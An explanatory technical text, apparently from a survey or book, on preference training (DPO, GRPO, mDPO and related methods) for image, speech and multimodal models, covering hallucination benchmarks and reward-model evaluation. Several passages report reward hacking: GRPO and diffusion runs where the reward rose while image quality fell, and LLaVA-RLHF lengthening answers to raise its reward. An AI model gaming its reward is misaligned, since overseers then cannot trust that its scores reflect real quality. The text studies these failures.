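GRPO had to be adapted for flow-matching models, which normally produce the same picture whenever they start from the same noise. The developers added a little random noise at each step. Each step then follows a bell curve centred near the model's prediction, so the software can compute how probable the step was and treat it much like a token.

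GenEval tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions. After both preference stages, the score rose from 0.87 to 0.91, with the largest gain in placing objects correctly, from 0.76 to 0.87. Preference training can therefore improve how closely pictures follow the prompt as well as how attractive they look, but these figures don't separate the effect of DPO from that of GRPO.

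Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 goes through a longer sequence of training stages. A first round of DPO on a large set of pairs makes generation more stable and editing more consistent, and a second round on a small, high-quality set improves realism. Together, the two rounds target distorted structures and visible artefacts. Tencent then uses MixGRPO, a form of GRPO, to make the images more beautiful and match the prompt more closely. In the last stage, two further reward-based methods, SRPO and ReDA, make the images more realistic and clearer.

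Not all of the more recent pipelines keep DPO. *Wan-Image* (2026) combines it with three methods that use reward models, while the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes GRPO after SFT, with no DPO stage.

| Model | Purpose of SFT | Use of DPO | Other preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Realism and detail | Large-scale training on best and worst pictures | GRPO for refinement |
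| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Varied subjects, editing, following instructions | Two rounds, against distortion and artefacts | MixGRPO, then SRPO and ReDA |
| Wan-Image | Beauty and following instructions | One of four methods in a cascade | ReFL, DenseGRPO, ReFMA |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Beauty, in about 10,000 steps | None described | GRPO with separate rewards |

Wan-Image's developers report that the full cascade raised its win score by 15% to 50% over the SFT model, depending on the type of task. HunyuanImage 3.0 had a net advantage of 14.1% over its predecessor when more than 100 professional evaluators compared images for 1,000 prompts. That comparison reflects every change between the two models, so it is weak evidence for the value of any one stage.

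*Lens* (2026) describes DPO-style methods as simpler and more stable than online reinforcement learning, so the choice between the two is much the same as it is for text.

### One label for several judgements

Suppose a user requests an image of two men in a small boat with a television. One picture includes everything requested but in dull light, and another is beautiful but has only one man. An annotator choosing between them has to weigh fidelity to the prompt against beauty. If the first picture also has a hand with six fingers, the annotator has to weigh technical quality too, but the preference label records only the chosen picture and not how these criteria were weighed.

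Developers can ask annotators to judge images by several criteria in a set order. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) put the match with the prompt first, then distortions, texture and finally beauty. But when both images come from strong models, they usually match the prompt and have no obvious distortions. Most choices then depend on texture and taste, so the reward model is trained on relatively few pairs where the match with the prompt decided the choice.

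Xu and colleagues compared this method with absolute scores. Annotators rated individual pictures from 1 to 5 on visual quality and on freedom from structural faults. The team trained one reward model on the comparisons and another on the scores, then used each to train an image model with reinforcement learning. The image model trained with the score-based reward model produced pictures with better texture and fewer artefacts. The team attributed this to the extra information in an absolute score.

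The experiment was meant to isolate that cause but doesn't. Annotators considered how well pictures matched the prompt when comparing them, but not when giving absolute scores, so they were answering different questions. The prompts for the scored pictures also came from portrait photographs. The published evidence is sample pictures for three prompts, without any measurements.

Their final system uses a separate reward model for each quality. For text-to-image generation, one judges the match with the prompt, another beauty, and a third the realism and attractiveness of people. GRPO compares pictures generated from the same prompt, and the advantage of each picture is

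A = Σₖ wₖ · (Rₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

where Rₖ is its score from reward model k, μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that model's scores in the group, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Portraits get more weight on the portrait reward, and pictures containing text get more on the match with the prompt.

Dividing by σₖ stops a reward model with widely spread scores from dominating. If fidelity scores range from 1 to 5 and beauty scores from 3.9 to 4.1, the two still have the same influence when weighted equally. But small, possibly random differences in beauty then count as much as large differences in fidelity. Xu and colleagues drop prompts for which the combined reward hardly varies, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it when only one reward is nearly constant.

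The full procedure, which also merges the separately trained generation and editing models, raised Qwen-Image-2.0's rating from 1,115 to 1,193 in a public arena. Users vote between two anonymous pictures, and an Elo system converts the votes into ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a 78-point lead corresponds to winning about 61% of direct comparisons. Each vote again combines taste, fidelity and technical quality, so the ratings can't explain why people liked the pictures more.

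### Uniform and over-saturated pictures

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) points out that thousands of different pictures can satisfy the same prompt. Preference training can reduce this variety even when people's preferences are weak. Suppose half of a model's landscapes show a sunset and half show midday, and people prefer the sunset 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sunset's reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, DPO's ideal policy would then show a sunset 98% of the time.

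Experiments support the general concern. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measures diversity by the average visual difference between pictures generated from one prompt and by the spread of features that represent their content. On both measures, standard DPO preserved less diversity than the paper's own method, and the difference grew during training. *SEE-DPO* (2024) reports reward hacking in diffusion models and finds that the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model reduces but doesn't prevent it. Both papers propose a remedy, so independent measurements would be stronger evidence.

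Low diversity isn't always a fault, because a model that follows a detailed prompt more closely has less room for variation. On the English version of OneIG-Bench, Qwen-Image scores 0.197 for diversity and 0.882 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.429 and 0.565 for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of preference training. A better test would be to compare several pictures per prompt from the same model before and after the preference stage.

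The evidence on over-saturated colours is less direct. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* lists over-saturation, inconsistent lighting and poor skin texture as common faults of AI-generated pictures, and describes SRPO as a way to reduce them. It doesn't attribute these faults to an earlier preference stage. Demonstrations may contribute too. Qwen-Image's developers selected bright pictures for SFT, although they had filtered out unnaturally saturated ones during pre-training.

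*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) does report "saturation" after training with reward models, but in a different sense. Pictures from AlignProp and DDPO, neither of which is a form of DPO, had become similar in style, background and sunlight. The paper's own method produced more varied pictures at the same level of reward, so a high reward doesn't require this uniformity.

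Xu and colleagues describe more severe failures in their GRPO runs. Training on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking and worse pictures within a few iterations. They slowed this by training on a subset of steps, mostly early ones, when the picture is still very noisy and its overall layout is taking shape.

Another failure involved classifier-free guidance, which strengthens a prompt's influence by exaggerating the difference between predictions with and without the prompt. When the team left guidance out, the reward kept rising while the model gradually lost its ability to reproduce artistic styles and well-known faces. When they used it in both sampling and training, the pictures eventually became incoherent. Using it only to generate the pictures for scoring avoided both problems. Developers should therefore regularly inspect pictures in several styles during training.

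### Generated speech

*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which the Thinker generates the text of the reply and the Talker generates the speech. The Talker produces speech as a sequence of tokens, so ordinary DPO applies.

A demonstration here consists of a request, the text of a reply and a recording of that reply. The Talker learns to continue the speech sequence from its context, and in the process learns how the text should sound, including rhythm, emotion and accent. Noisy recordings can teach it errors. In speech generation, "hallucination" usually means audio that departs from the intended text, for example by adding or skipping words.

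For DPO, the developers paired good and bad generated versions of the same reply to make the Talker render a text reliably each time. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) reports that, for the successor model, further training on high-quality recordings reduces hallucinations caused by noisy data. DPO on pairs built from varied multilingual speech then makes generation more stable and helps it work across languages. For the next version, described in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the developers base the pairs on human annotations and add online reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards.

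Speech is easier to check than pictures in one respect, because software can transcribe the audio and compare it with the intended text. If the Talker skips one word of a ten-word reply, the word error rate is 10%. But a reply can have every word correct and still be spoken in a flat or inappropriate tone, so human comparisons are still useful for judging naturalness and emotion.

In Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, the Talker goes through a final round of fine-tuning on demonstrations after DPO, to adopt specific voices and sound more natural. This order lets the developers correct general speech errors once and then add voices to the improved model. But the final recordings can introduce new errors or weaken DPO's improvements, so a developer should measure the word error rate again for every voice.

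## When preference training ignores the image

In a multimodal preference pair, the label depends on the image, but the wording of the two answers may be enough to predict it. The model can then learn an unconditional preference, which applies whatever the image shows.

In the boat pair, the rejected answer invents fishing poles. Training could lower the loss by making the model better at recognising fishing poles, or by making it less likely to mention them in any description of a boat. The second change works just as well on this pair without requiring better vision, but the model would then also leave out fishing poles that are in the image.

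The DPO loss can't distinguish an update that ignores the image from one that depends on it. Suppose an update raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the rejected answer's by 10, whatever the image. With β at 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.1 × (10 − (−10)) = 2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127. It falls by the same amount if the update changes the log-probabilities this way only when the model sees the right photograph.

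Differences in length, style or caution can also reveal which answer is labelled as preferred. DropoutNTP's rejected answers, which the model itself writes without the image, should contain fewer of these clues.

### Training with the images removed

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested for unconditional preferences by removing the images from the training data. They used DPO to train two copies of Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 10,000 preference pairs from *Silkie*'s dataset with the images included, and the other on the same pairs without the images, so that the loss compared the two answers given only the question.

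On MMHal-Bench, the original model scored 2.11 out of 6 and the copy trained with images scored 2.28. The copy trained without images did about as well or slightly better. Adding more pairs didn't help ordinary DPO either.

This result is striking, but the evidence is limited. DPO's gain of 0.17 amounts to only 16 points over 96 questions, so chance could hide a modest contribution from the images. The experiment also covers only one model and one benchmark. It shows that the images added nothing measurable to the training, but it does not show that the trained model ignores images when it answers.

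### How mDPO brings the image into the comparison

The remedy, mDPO, keeps the ordinary pair and adds two terms to the loss:

1. **The ordinary pair.** Given the full image, the model learns to prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one.
2. **The image pair.** The question and the chosen answer stay the same, but a random crop replaces the image. The model learns to make the answer more probable with the full image than with the crop.
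3. **The anchor.** A third term pushes the chosen answer's probability above its value under the reference model, to counter likelihood displacement.

The three terms have equal weight:

L = −ln σ(β(a − b)) − ln σ(β(a − a′)) − ln σ(βa − δ)

Here a′ is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability when the model sees the crop, and δ is the anchor, which Wang and colleagues set to 0. The table compares two invented updates with β set to 0.1.

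| | Learns from wording only | Also uses the image |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer, full image (a) | +10 | +10 |
| Chosen answer, crop (a′) | +10 | −10 |
| Rejected answer, full image (b) | −10 | −10 |
| Ordinary pair's loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Image pair's loss | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| Anchor's loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Sum | 1.133 | 0.567 |

If the model learns to prefer an answer for its wording alone, the answer's probability rises equally for both images. The increase cancels out of a − a′, so the image pair's loss stays at its starting value.

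The best crop size was "0–20%", but the paper is unclear about whether this is the share of the image kept or removed. It describes the crop as containing too little visual information, which suggests the share kept. But a later paper describes the same kind of crop as preserving most of the original, so anyone reproducing the method should try both readings.

The other settings were three passes over the data, a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and LoRA at rank 64. Ordinary DPO used these settings too.

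### What mDPO gained and what it cost

All figures in the table are percentages except the MMHal-Bench score. Higher is better for that score and for coverage.

| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
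| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Bunny hallucinated much less after mDPO, but its descriptions' coverage of what was in the images also fell by 8.2 points. Some of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects, which gave the model fewer chances to make a mistake. That can't explain all of it, because the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated also fell, from 8.9% to 4.6% on Object HalBench. LLaVA's coverage stayed slightly above its original level.

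Ordinary DPO had opposite effects on LLaVA's two main hallucination measures. The rate rose by eight points on MMHal-Bench and fell by almost six on Object HalBench, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could have reported either success or failure. (The figures match those for GPT-4V's ratings in the DA-DPO paper, so the two papers probably describe the same run.)

Half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench, when both were used to train Bunny, came from questions with a false premise. Bunny scored 0.83 on these before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Its score on questions about attributes, such as colour, fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO.

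Wang and colleagues conclude that the image pair matters more than the anchor. Adding only the image pair to DPO raised Bunny's score by 0.22, and adding only the anchor raised it by 0.08. Adding both raised it by 0.68, so most of the improvement depended on combining them. This is likely because the image pair's loss, like DPO's, allows likelihood displacement, which the anchor counteracts.

Two years later, *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) still describes models' reliance on text over images as a central challenge of multimodal preference training.

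### Where edited images make poor negatives

If the rejected image is always the cropped one, the model can lower the image pair's loss for the wrong reason, by learning to recognise crops and making every answer less probable when it sees one. It can use the traces left by noise, blur and digital retouching in the same way.

The crop may also still contain the evidence. If the question is whether there is a television in the boat, and the crop shows the television, "Yes" is correct for both images, but the loss trains the model to assign it a lower probability for the crop.

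*Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) proposes giving each image its own preferred answer. If an edited photograph shows fishing poles, the description that mentions poles is preferred for that photograph, so training does not reward the model for rejecting edited images in general.

Another objection is that DPO's derivation doesn't justify the image pair. The pair has two inputs, the full image and the crop, so their Z terms differ and don't cancel as they do in DPO. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that ignoring this difference makes models pay too much attention to uninformative images and reason too little about complex ones. The image-pair loss can still be useful as a plain contrast between two images, and mDPO's results suggest that it is.

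In *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, Kim and Yoon (2026) replaced edited images with real ones. They searched about 17 million images for pairs that CLIP scores as nearly identical but DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, scores as different. One pair shows a monarch butterfly on orange flowers, facing right in one picture and left in the other. GPT-4o wrote a question and two matching answers for each of about 5,000 pairs.

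JoMPO applies DPO to both pictures, swapping the preference labels between them. This is enough to remove the reward for preferring one answer regardless of the image. If the model favours "left" over "right" by β(a − b) = 2 for both butterflies, the loss drops to 0.127 on one picture but rises to 2.127 on the other. The total is 2.254, compared with 1.386 when the model has no preference.

JoMPO also ranks three conditions by how probable they should make each answer. The matching picture ranks first because it supports the answer, no picture ranks second, and the mismatched picture ranks last because it contradicts the answer. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and every trained version used the same pairs.

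| Training | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 | 2.01 |
| DPO | 28.3 | 26.8 | 59.0 | 2.42 |
| DPO with cropped images | 26.0 | 23.0 | 57.6 | 2.43 |
| JoMPO | 12.3 | 20.8 | 58.9 | 2.77 |

Coverage rose here instead of falling. Ordinary DPO also did well, probably because the two answers in each pair differ mainly in a visible detail. But accuracy fell from 68.5% to 63.7% on ScienceQA, where many questions depend more on knowledge than on the picture.

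Both studies compared several kinds of rejected image. The models and training data differ, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

| Rejected image | Bunny-3B with mDPO, MMHal-Bench score | Bunny-3B with mDPO, Object HalBench rate | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, similar image | – | – | 2.44 |
| Crop, 0–20% | 2.96 | 27.0 | – |
| Crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7 | – |
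| Crop, as tested by Kim and Yoon | – | – | 2.42 |
| Standard image augmentation | 2.82 | 32.3 | – |
| Heavy noise | – | – | 2.39 |
| Black image | – | – | 2.39 |
| Random image | 2.81 | 40.7 | 2.35 |

Random images did worst in every column, presumably because they are too easy to tell apart from the correct image. On Object HalBench, they gave Bunny no advantage over the anchor alone, which reached 40.3%. But a real, similar image beat a crop by only 0.02, so a crop is a reasonable choice for ordinary photographs. JoMPO's advantage comes mostly from the ranking and the swapped labels, without which its score fell from 2.77 to 2.36.

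### Real slides with the opposite finding

Edited images are much less effective when the evidence is subtle. Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue scans that can contain billions of pixels. A finding such as necrosis (dead tissue) is a pattern spread across the scan, so a simple crop can't turn a scan with necrosis into a convincing scan without it.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, used pathology reports to find a second real slide instead of editing an image. The two slides come from different patients with the same cancer type at the same institution, but their reports give opposite findings. For example, the answer to whether necrosis is present in a breast tumour is "Present" for one slide and "Absent" for the other. Their loss, Pair-DPO, trains the model to make each answer more probable with its own slide than with the other one.

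Anything the model can infer from the question or the type of cancer affects both slides equally, so it cancels out. Choosing slides from one institution also cancels out differences in staining and scanners.

They compared this with an mDPO-style method that removes the relevant tiles from a slide to make the rejected image. Every run started from the same SFT model and lasted 2,000 steps. Sensitivity is the total difference between the answer probabilities for the two slides, and ranges from 0 to 2. Direction is the percentage of changed answers that change the right way; chance would give 50%.

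| Training | Sensitivity | Direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None after SFT | 0.072 | 59.1 |
| More SFT | 0.084 | 60.5 |
| SFT with edited pairs | 0.090 | 60.7 |
| SFT with real pairs | 0.108 | 65.5 |
| Edited pairs only | 0.067 | 57.7 |
| Real pairs only | 0.190 | 64.8 |

Training on edited pairs alone left the model no more sensitive to the slide than before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it learned to detect the missing tiles. Real pairs more than doubled sensitivity, to 0.190, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. This is partly because a report describes the whole specimen while a slide shows one section, so some labels don't match what is visible.

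They also tested the method on eight general models with NaturalBench, where each question comes with two photographs and has a different correct answer for each. A model earns credit for a group of two questions and two photographs only if it gets all four answers right. SFT on these pairs raised the score by 5.1 to 10.0 points, and Pair-DPO added another 0.1 to 4.3. Demonstrations can therefore produce most of the gain when they are balanced in this way, because a model can't fit opposite answers to the same question without using the image.

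### Reweighting words and reasoning steps

Two other methods from 2026 keep the original image in the preference pair and change how much each part of the training counts.

Some earlier methods give more weight to words whose probability depends strongly on the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* that these are the words the model can already see evidence for. If the model recognises the men in a photograph but not the ships, such a method strengthens "men" and neglects "ships".

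Their method, UE-DPO, looks for words like "ships" in three steps:

1. It blurs the image and records the word the model would now choose.
2. It shows the model the clear image and compares the raw scores of that guess and the actual word. If the guess scores higher, the model is relying on language habits.
3. In the chosen answer, it considers the 40% of words that blurring affects least and raises their weight by up to 30%, with the largest increases for the words that lose most clearly to the guess.

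UE-DPO lowers the weight of some image-dependent words in the rejected answer, because a rejected answer can contain correct observations.

UE-DPO's benefit over DPO depended on the data. When LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on 5,700 pairs from RLHF-V, its AMBER hallucination rate was 22.9% with DPO and 17.4% with UE-DPO. With 16,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, the rates were 13.4% and 12.5%. Switching DPO from the RLHF-V pairs to the RLAIF-V pairs lowered the rate more than UE-DPO's reweighting did on either dataset.

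On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ordinary DPO again had mixed results, lowering the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 43.2% to 30.6% but raising it on MMHal-Bench from 49% to 52%. UE-DPO lowered both rates, to 16.7% and 41% respectively. But accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 90.0% to 86.2% with DPO and 85.1% with UE-DPO. The paper attributes this to the models becoming more cautious and answering "yes" less often.

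UE-DPO can also encourage guessing. In one of the paper's examples, the chosen answer mentions other people in the distant background, and UE-DPO adds weight to those words because the model can't make the people out. If the encoder doesn't capture them at all, the model can only learn to guess, just as it would from demonstrations that describe invisible details.

In *Groc-PO*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) add preferences for the steps before the final answer. For each of 5,733 images, they built three preference pairs, or 17,199 in all. The first pair compares lists of objects and their attributes, the second is an existing RLHF-V pair, and the third compares answers to a reasoning question. Each prompt includes the chosen answers from the earlier steps. The loss gives more weight to later steps and to pairs that the model doesn't yet separate well.

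LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.01 to 2.76. It reached only 2.24 with the same data and the ordinary DPO loss, and 2.17 with the earlier answers removed from the prompts. The extra pairs therefore helped little without the new weights. The score was also sensitive to the choice of weights. Raising the importance of each later step by 25% gave 2.76, while a 50% increase gave 2.40 and no increase gave 2.42. This narrow peak may be partly luck, since the benchmark has only 96 questions.

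The design could even encourage preferences that don't depend on the image. By the third step, the prompt contains a correct object list and description, so the model may be able to choose the better answer from the text alone. Training a copy without the images would show whether it can.

### The no-image control

Anyone who can run DPO can repeat the test that exposed the problem:

1. Train one copy of the SFT model on the preference pairs as usual.
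2. Train a second copy on the same pairs with the same settings, but remove the images for both the policy and the reference model.
3. Test both copies with images, on questions whose answers depend on the picture.
4. Repeat both runs with different random seeds, because the difference between two runs can be larger than the contribution of the images.

If the second copy does as well as the first, the images contributed nothing that the test can detect. The improvement may still be real, since a model can learn from text alone to give fuller answers or follow a format, but it isn't evidence of better vision. If the labels came from a reward model that reads only text, the two copies may well perform alike.

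A related check compares a model's answers with and without the image, and needs no second training run. Zhang and colleagues asked 17 models about cancer spread in 129 slides, once with the whole slide, once with only the region that experts had marked, and once with a blank image. Most models gave the same answers each time. On another dataset, SmartPath-R1 scored 48.2% with the slides and 51.2% without them.

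To combine accuracy with use of the image, they multiply two numbers:

accuracy with image × (accuracy with image − accuracy with blank) / (1 − accuracy with blank)

The paper's own model, PairSlide, was right 67.35% of the time with slides and 57.76% with blank images. From these figures, the abstract reports a gain of 15.29% from image evidence, but the difference is 9.6 percentage points. PairSlide also had the highest accuracy of all the models with blank images, so its training improved its guesses from text as well.

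When the input contains both an image and a passage of text, their order needs checking too. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes using DPO on 1,834 pairs to teach a model not to follow misleading passages shown as images. Before training, the model favoured whichever came second, the image or the text. DPO slightly reduced this bias when the image came second but strengthened it when the text did, so a test in only one order would have missed one of these changes.

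A developer can quickly check the preferences themselves by computing β(a − b) on held-out pairs, first with the right image and then without an image, using the same input for the reference model each time. If the average is 2.0 with the image and 1.9 without it, the model has learned to tell the answers apart almost entirely by their wording.

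## What preference data leaves out or gets wrong

Even when a model makes full use of the image, it can learn too little or the wrong thing from preference pairs. Casper, Davies and colleagues described most of the reasons in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They separated problems that better RLHF could solve from those they considered fundamental, which developers can only avoid or work around.

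Some of these problems have eased since then. Developers can now test multimodal reward models on public benchmarks, and for many mathematical questions a program can replace the human judge. Two of the fundamental problems remain: a single reward can't represent the preferences of people who disagree, and a model trained heavily on an imperfect reward learns to exploit its flaws.

### One bit for a whole answer

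A label that marks one of two answers as better carries at most one bit of information, but identifying one wrong token among 300 would take about eight bits (log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2). DPO therefore treats each answer as a whole. If the rejected description of the boat has 300 tokens and only "fishing poles" is wrong, the loss pushes down the log-probability of every token with equal weight, including the correct ones. The only exception is an opening that both answers share, because its terms cancel out.

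The model can still learn which words were wrong by averaging over many pairs, at least for common mistakes. Suppose a hallucinated phrase appears in the rejected answer 60% of the time and in the chosen one 40%. Over 100 such pairs, training lowers the phrase's probability about 20 more times than it raises it. For a correct phrase that is equally common in both answers, chance alone produces a difference of around 10 in either direction, so a difference of 20 is noticeable. Over five pairs, the expected difference is 1 and the chance variation is about 2, so a rare mistake is hard to distinguish from chance.

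Ordinary preference data records which of two answers an annotator preferred, but not whether either is acceptable. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) asked annotators whether each answer in a pair of long, general answers was correct, as well as which was better. This let them separate pairs with one correct answer from pairs in which both were right or both wrong.

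Checking only the final answer, as MMPR's program does, also accepts solutions with faulty reasoning. For exam questions and mathematical problems, Yasunaga and colleagues sampled ten solutions from one model and paired a solution that reached the right answer with one that didn't. Experts discarded 40% of these pairs because the solution with the right answer contained flawed reasoning. The solutions came from models available in late 2024, so the share may be lower with newer models.

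More detailed feedback helps. Segment-level correction shows where the mistake was, and separate correctness ratings reveal pairs in which neither answer is good. But both take more work, and Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250 an hour. Casper and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between how much feedback conveys and how efficiently people can give it. Models that check one claim at a time have since made detailed feedback much cheaper, though it still contains errors.

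### Disagreement that no score can represent

A reward model gives each answer one score, which puts all the answers in a single order, but the majority preferences of several people may have no such order. Suppose three annotators rank three descriptions of the boat photograph: one short and accurate, one detailed but with a mistake, and one detailed but full of cautious phrases such as "this may be".

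| Annotator | Priority | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Quick, plain answers | Short | Detailed | Cautious |
| Ben | As much detail as possible | Detailed | Cautious | Short |
| Chloe | No false claims | Cautious | Short | Detailed |

Ana and Chloe prefer the short description to the detailed one. Ana and Ben prefer the detailed one to the cautious one. Ben and Chloe prefer the cautious one to the short one. To match these majorities, the scores would have to satisfy

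r(short) > r(detailed) > r(cautious) > r(short)

which is impossible, although each annotator's own ranking is perfectly consistent.

The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three descriptions the same score, so it predicts 50% for every comparison and has a loss of 0.693 per vote. Predicting the actual two-to-one splits would lower the loss to 0.637, but no set of scores can produce those predictions. Equal scores don't train the policy to favour any description, even though every annotator has a clear favourite.

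Conflicting preferences are common in real data. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, used about 94,000 human judgements on answers that 19 models gave to questions about videos. They combined the annotators' preferences into a graph with 57,998 links, each from a better answer to a worse one. A greedy algorithm then removed links until no cycles remained, leaving 45,036. The 22% removed may overstate the problem, because some links may only reflect annotators being split between two answers, and a greedy algorithm can remove more links than necessary.

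Benchmarks often leave out contested cases. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped pairs on which three annotators gave three different verdicts, and pairs that the majority considered equal. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a reward model's accuracy on them doesn't measure how it handles contested cases.

One remedy is to score answers together. The pairwise reward model in Ministral 3 reads both answers at once, so in principle it can represent cyclic preferences. Yang, Ma and colleagues built a reward model that reads all the candidates in one sequence, so an answer's score can depend on the answers before it. Neither design determines which description the policy should write. When people want different things, a developer can keep a separate reward for each quality and choose the weights, or train the model to follow a user's request for a short or detailed answer.

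### Mistakes the judge doesn't notice

A judge that misses a visual mistake may choose between responses by length or tone instead. Casper and colleagues point out that a language model can sound confident when it is wrong, and that people may reward it for sounding confident.

Suppose the longer of two descriptions always contains a mistake. The judge notices the mistake and rejects the description in 30% of pairs, and otherwise picks the longer description 80% of the time. The false description then wins 56% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.8). Random labelling errors average out in a large dataset, but with this bias, more pairs would only train the model more reliably to prefer the false description. Such a bias can lead a policy to raise its reward by writing longer answers, as LLaVA-RLHF's did.

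Length bias can also favour short answers. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found that the chosen answer was longer in 67.8% of pairs from RLHF-V and 59.8% from VLFeedback, but only 31.5% from POVID.

Response length can also distort benchmark scores. One part of Multimodal RewardBench includes questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the correct reply is that this is unclear. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested reward models made of one linear layer on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL model. The version built on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on this part, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 19%. They attribute the difference to length, because the correlation between reward and response length had opposite signs in the two versions. Neither result shows whether the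 reward model recognises social bias.

Developers can remove some of these clues when they build the pairs. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) usually had one model write all the candidate answers to a prompt, so that style would reveal less about quality. GPT-5.2 then scored the answers against a reference answer, first side by side and then individually, and the team kept only the pairs on which both sets of scores agreed. This filter cut the data from 405,000 pairs to 337,000, but the resulting reward model's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench rose from 77.2% to 78.8%.

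Reference answers also make the choice of judge less important. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash graded the same models using the same reference answers. No model's score varied by more than 3.6 points between judges, and no judge detectably favoured its own developer's models. But the three judges could share blind spots, and open-ended requests often have no reference answer.

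### How well models judge answers about images

A model judge makes visual errors of its own. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes cases where the judge can't make out the relevant detail from cases where the answer influences its reasoning, such as when it treats fishing poles as present in the picture because the answer mentions them. With the open judge Flex-Judge-VL-7B, the first kind of error affected 9.4% of judgements and the second 14.1%. Further training reduced these rates to 6.7% and 7.6%.

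Two benchmarks measure how often a judge picks the better answer. The first, *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), has 932 hand-checked answer pairs about general requests and hallucination, taken from public datasets and kept only if four small models all misjudged them. It also has 318 reasoning pairs that were not filtered by the small models.

They conclude that judges fail mainly at seeing rather than reasoning, because error rates exceeded 67% on questions of existence and recognition but were 41.8% on reasoning. The filter explains at least part of this gap, since it kept general and hallucination pairs only if the small models misjudged them, but was not applied to reasoning pairs. The filter also explains how Qwen2-VL-7B could score 28.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because that model was one of the four used to select the pairs.

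Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs, 4,711 of them public, covering general correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual questions. When it launched in February 2025, the best judges reached 72% accuracy.

Later scores are higher. The table gives accuracy in per cent. VL-RewardBench's overall figure counts every pair equally, while its category average gives equal weight to general requests, hallucination and reasoning. Proxy-GRM, from *Rationale Matters* (2026), writes a critique before choosing the better response.

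| Judge | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, category average | Multimodal RewardBench | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 62.4 | 70.8 | Zhang, Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 75.3 | Zhang, Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | – | 75.0 | 64.6 | Yang, Ma and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 68.6 | 78.2 | Yang, Ma and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 70.5 | 82.4 | Yang, Ma and colleagues |
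| Linear layer on Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.4 | 64.9 | 73.3 | Li, Fan and colleagues |
| Joint scoring, Molmo2-4B | – | 82.2 | 73.2 | Yang, Ma and colleagues |
| Proxy-GRM, best version on each test | 75.2 | – | 85.6 | *Rationale Matters* |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 | Zhang, Zhao and colleagues |

Specialised reward models now lead both tests, but the ranking depends on the benchmark. The reward models' developers measured these scores themselves. The general models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

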